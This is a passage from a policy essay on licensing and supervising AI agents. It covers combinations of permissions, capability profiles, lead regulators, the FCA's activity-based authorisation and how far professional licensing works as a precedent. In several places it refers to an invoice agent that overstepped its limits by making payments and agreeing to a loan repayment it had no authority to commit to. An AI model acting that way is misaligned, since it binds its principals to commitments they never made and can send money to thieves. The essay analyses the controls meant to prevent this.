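One remedy is to allow payments only after the warehouse has recorded a delivery in a system the agent can't edit. This would have blocked all four payments. It would also stop some legitimate deposits, which a clerk could release by hand. But the rule works because somebody thought of this combination of acts. If an agent has 20 permitted acts, there are 190 pairs and 3.2 million possible sequences of five. Most are harmless, but nobody can test them all.

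Another remedy is to split the work between agents. IMDA advises against building one all-powerful agent when several narrow ones would do. Splitting limits what a thief can do with one stolen login, but it would not have stopped the loan, because a separate payments agent would have seen four valid invoices from a known supplier. IMDA also warns that testing agents one at a time can't predict how they will behave together. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from a forum of four British regulators, says that harm can arise across a network of agents even if each one appears benign.

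The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) has a better starting point. It proposes a written authorisation, called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, for each deployment of an AI system. The profile records the scope of the work, what the system may do, the controls on it, the evidence behind the authorisation, who is accountable, and when to review it. If several agents work together, the profile treats them as one system. A regulator could similarly treat payments plus correspondence as a new domain that needs its own supervised stage, during which a clerk would see the emails and payments together and probably notice the loan.

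Reviewing every combination of domains could become expensive. A restaurant's agent that works in five domains has 26 combinations of two or more. But the regulator could concentrate on the 15 that include payments and skip the combinations that nobody wants to use.

The World Economic Forum also separates authority to speak for a company from authority to commit it to something. The invoice agent blurred the two when it agreed to the repayment. Recording the distinction in a profile doesn't enforce it. Software can block a payment much more reliably than it can tell "we would like to help" from "we agree", and a court might hold the customer to the promise even if no money had moved. The profile is also one company's own document, so it can't cover the supplier's agent, which may belong to another firm with different rules. The Forum says deployments across several organisations need extra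 governance, particularly where no single authority exists.

### Which regulator would answer

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) might examine the payments and the loan, and the Information Commission might examine any personal data in the emails. Each could find nothing wrong with its own part, and neither would have an obvious duty to ask whether one agent should have held both permissions.

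DRCF says that a single retail assistant could raise questions for all four of its members, which also include the competition authority and the communications regulator, Ofcom. But the forum can't settle a disagreement between them, because it is voluntary and has no power to direct its members (Rijo, 2026, *DRCF*). A House of Lords committee recommended in 2021 giving it the power to resolve conflicts. The government refused the following year, arguing that such a body might confuse the regulators' independence and accountability.

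Firms don't always approach every regulator either. In a joint letter to ministers about personal AI agents in November 2026, the four regulators said that some firms had engaged early, but that engagement had not been consistently early or open "across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

A licence that spans several domains should therefore name a lead regulator with power to suspend the whole agent. The natural choice is the regulator that covers the most harmful act. For the invoice agent, that is the FCA, because of the payments. The lead would sometimes misjudge questions outside its field, and the other regulators would have to advise it. This is still better than leaving a gap between two agencies, as California did over stalled robotaxis in San Diego.

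### Drawing the line by activity

Financial law already limits what firms may do without defining what their software is for. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents. According to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026), the important change comes when an agent stops giving information and starts acting. Once an agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the firm behind it has to work out which of those activities need FCA authorisation.

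A firm can't avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, adds that some products may need authorisation at launch and others may change in ways that require it later, so the FCA will keep assessing them. This approach suits general-purpose systems because the duty to be authorised arises when an agent begins a regulated activity, so nobody has to predict its every use in advance.

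The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says an AI system that only stores payment details or passes them to a merchant may need no authorisation, while one that starts payments or holds funds may be providing a regulated service. In the second case, licensing by domain still leaves it unclear whether the platform, the operator or another institution must hold the licence.

Activities that consist only of words are harder to control. Albu reports that the FCA lists financial advice, payment services and credit broking among the activities that may need authorisation. Software can block a payment command, but a model gives advice with the same text it uses for everything else. A chatbot that says savings accounts pay between 3% and 5% is giving information. If it knows that the user has £10,000 in a poor account and says where to move it, it may be giving advice. The FCA acknowledges that a model's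 use of personal context makes these questions complex, and it expects clear disclaimers backed by operational safeguards. The safeguards matter more, because a user can read a disclaimer and follow the advice anyway.

The FCA also wants financial firms to consider the agents their customers use. A bank should work out how to tell that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions at all. The bank can then act as a second check on the boundary by refusing payments that the agent should not have ordered. To do so, it needs a reliable way to check the agent's permissions, and a public register of licensed agents and their limits would help.

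The FCA asks firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and can control the risks, and it holds senior managers responsible. Authorisation of this kind is not a staged licence, so a regulator would have to add the stages, including the record that would justify more autonomy. Demand may force regulators to consider this fairly soon. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports research for the FCA which suggests that about a fifth of British adults may be likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals they set. The research accompanied the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which recommended in July that the FCA consider whether its existing boundaries still fit. *The Mills Review* also warns that as AI moves from recommending to acting, the risk shifts from harm within one firm towards harm across the whole system.

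### Whether fuzzy human professions are a good precedent

Supporters of domain licences can reply that human professions have fuzzy borders too. A pharmacist who recommends a cough medicine comes close to making a diagnosis, and an accountant who explains a tax rule comes close to giving legal advice. Governments license these professions anyway and leave the hard cases to complaints and tribunals. This is a good answer to the objection that a licence is useless unless its boundary is exact. Most invoices are easy to identify, and a regulator can supervise those while lawyers argue about the rest.

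Professional licensing is a weaker model for enforcement, because people largely keep themselves within their profession. An accountant doesn't attempt surgery, partly for lack of skill and partly for fear of prison. The World Economic Forum compares taking on an agent to taking on an employee, but limits the comparison to structure, because agents lack clear legal status, moral responsibility and a reputation to protect. A general-purpose model also still appears skilled outside its licensed domain. It may write a loan agreement as fluently as a delivery note, so neither the agent nor the person reading its work gets a clear signal that it has left that domain.

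Borderline cases are more serious when a system handles a high volume of tasks. Suppose one task in 1,000 is borderline. An accountant who does 2,000 tasks a year handles two borderline cases, while an agent that makes 100,000 payments a month handles 1,200 a year. If a tribunal takes six months to rule on the first case, the agent will have decided about 600 more, probably in much the same way.

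Once the tribunal has ruled, the agent's maker can apply the ruling to every copy with one update, test whether the update works, and search the logs for earlier cases that went wrong, which no professional body can do with its members. A fuzzy border is therefore acceptable where people can repair the mistakes made before the ruling. For example, the invoice agent can have some freedom in wording its emails, but only a clerk should be able to change a supplier's bank details, because money sent to a thief may be gone before any tribunal meets.
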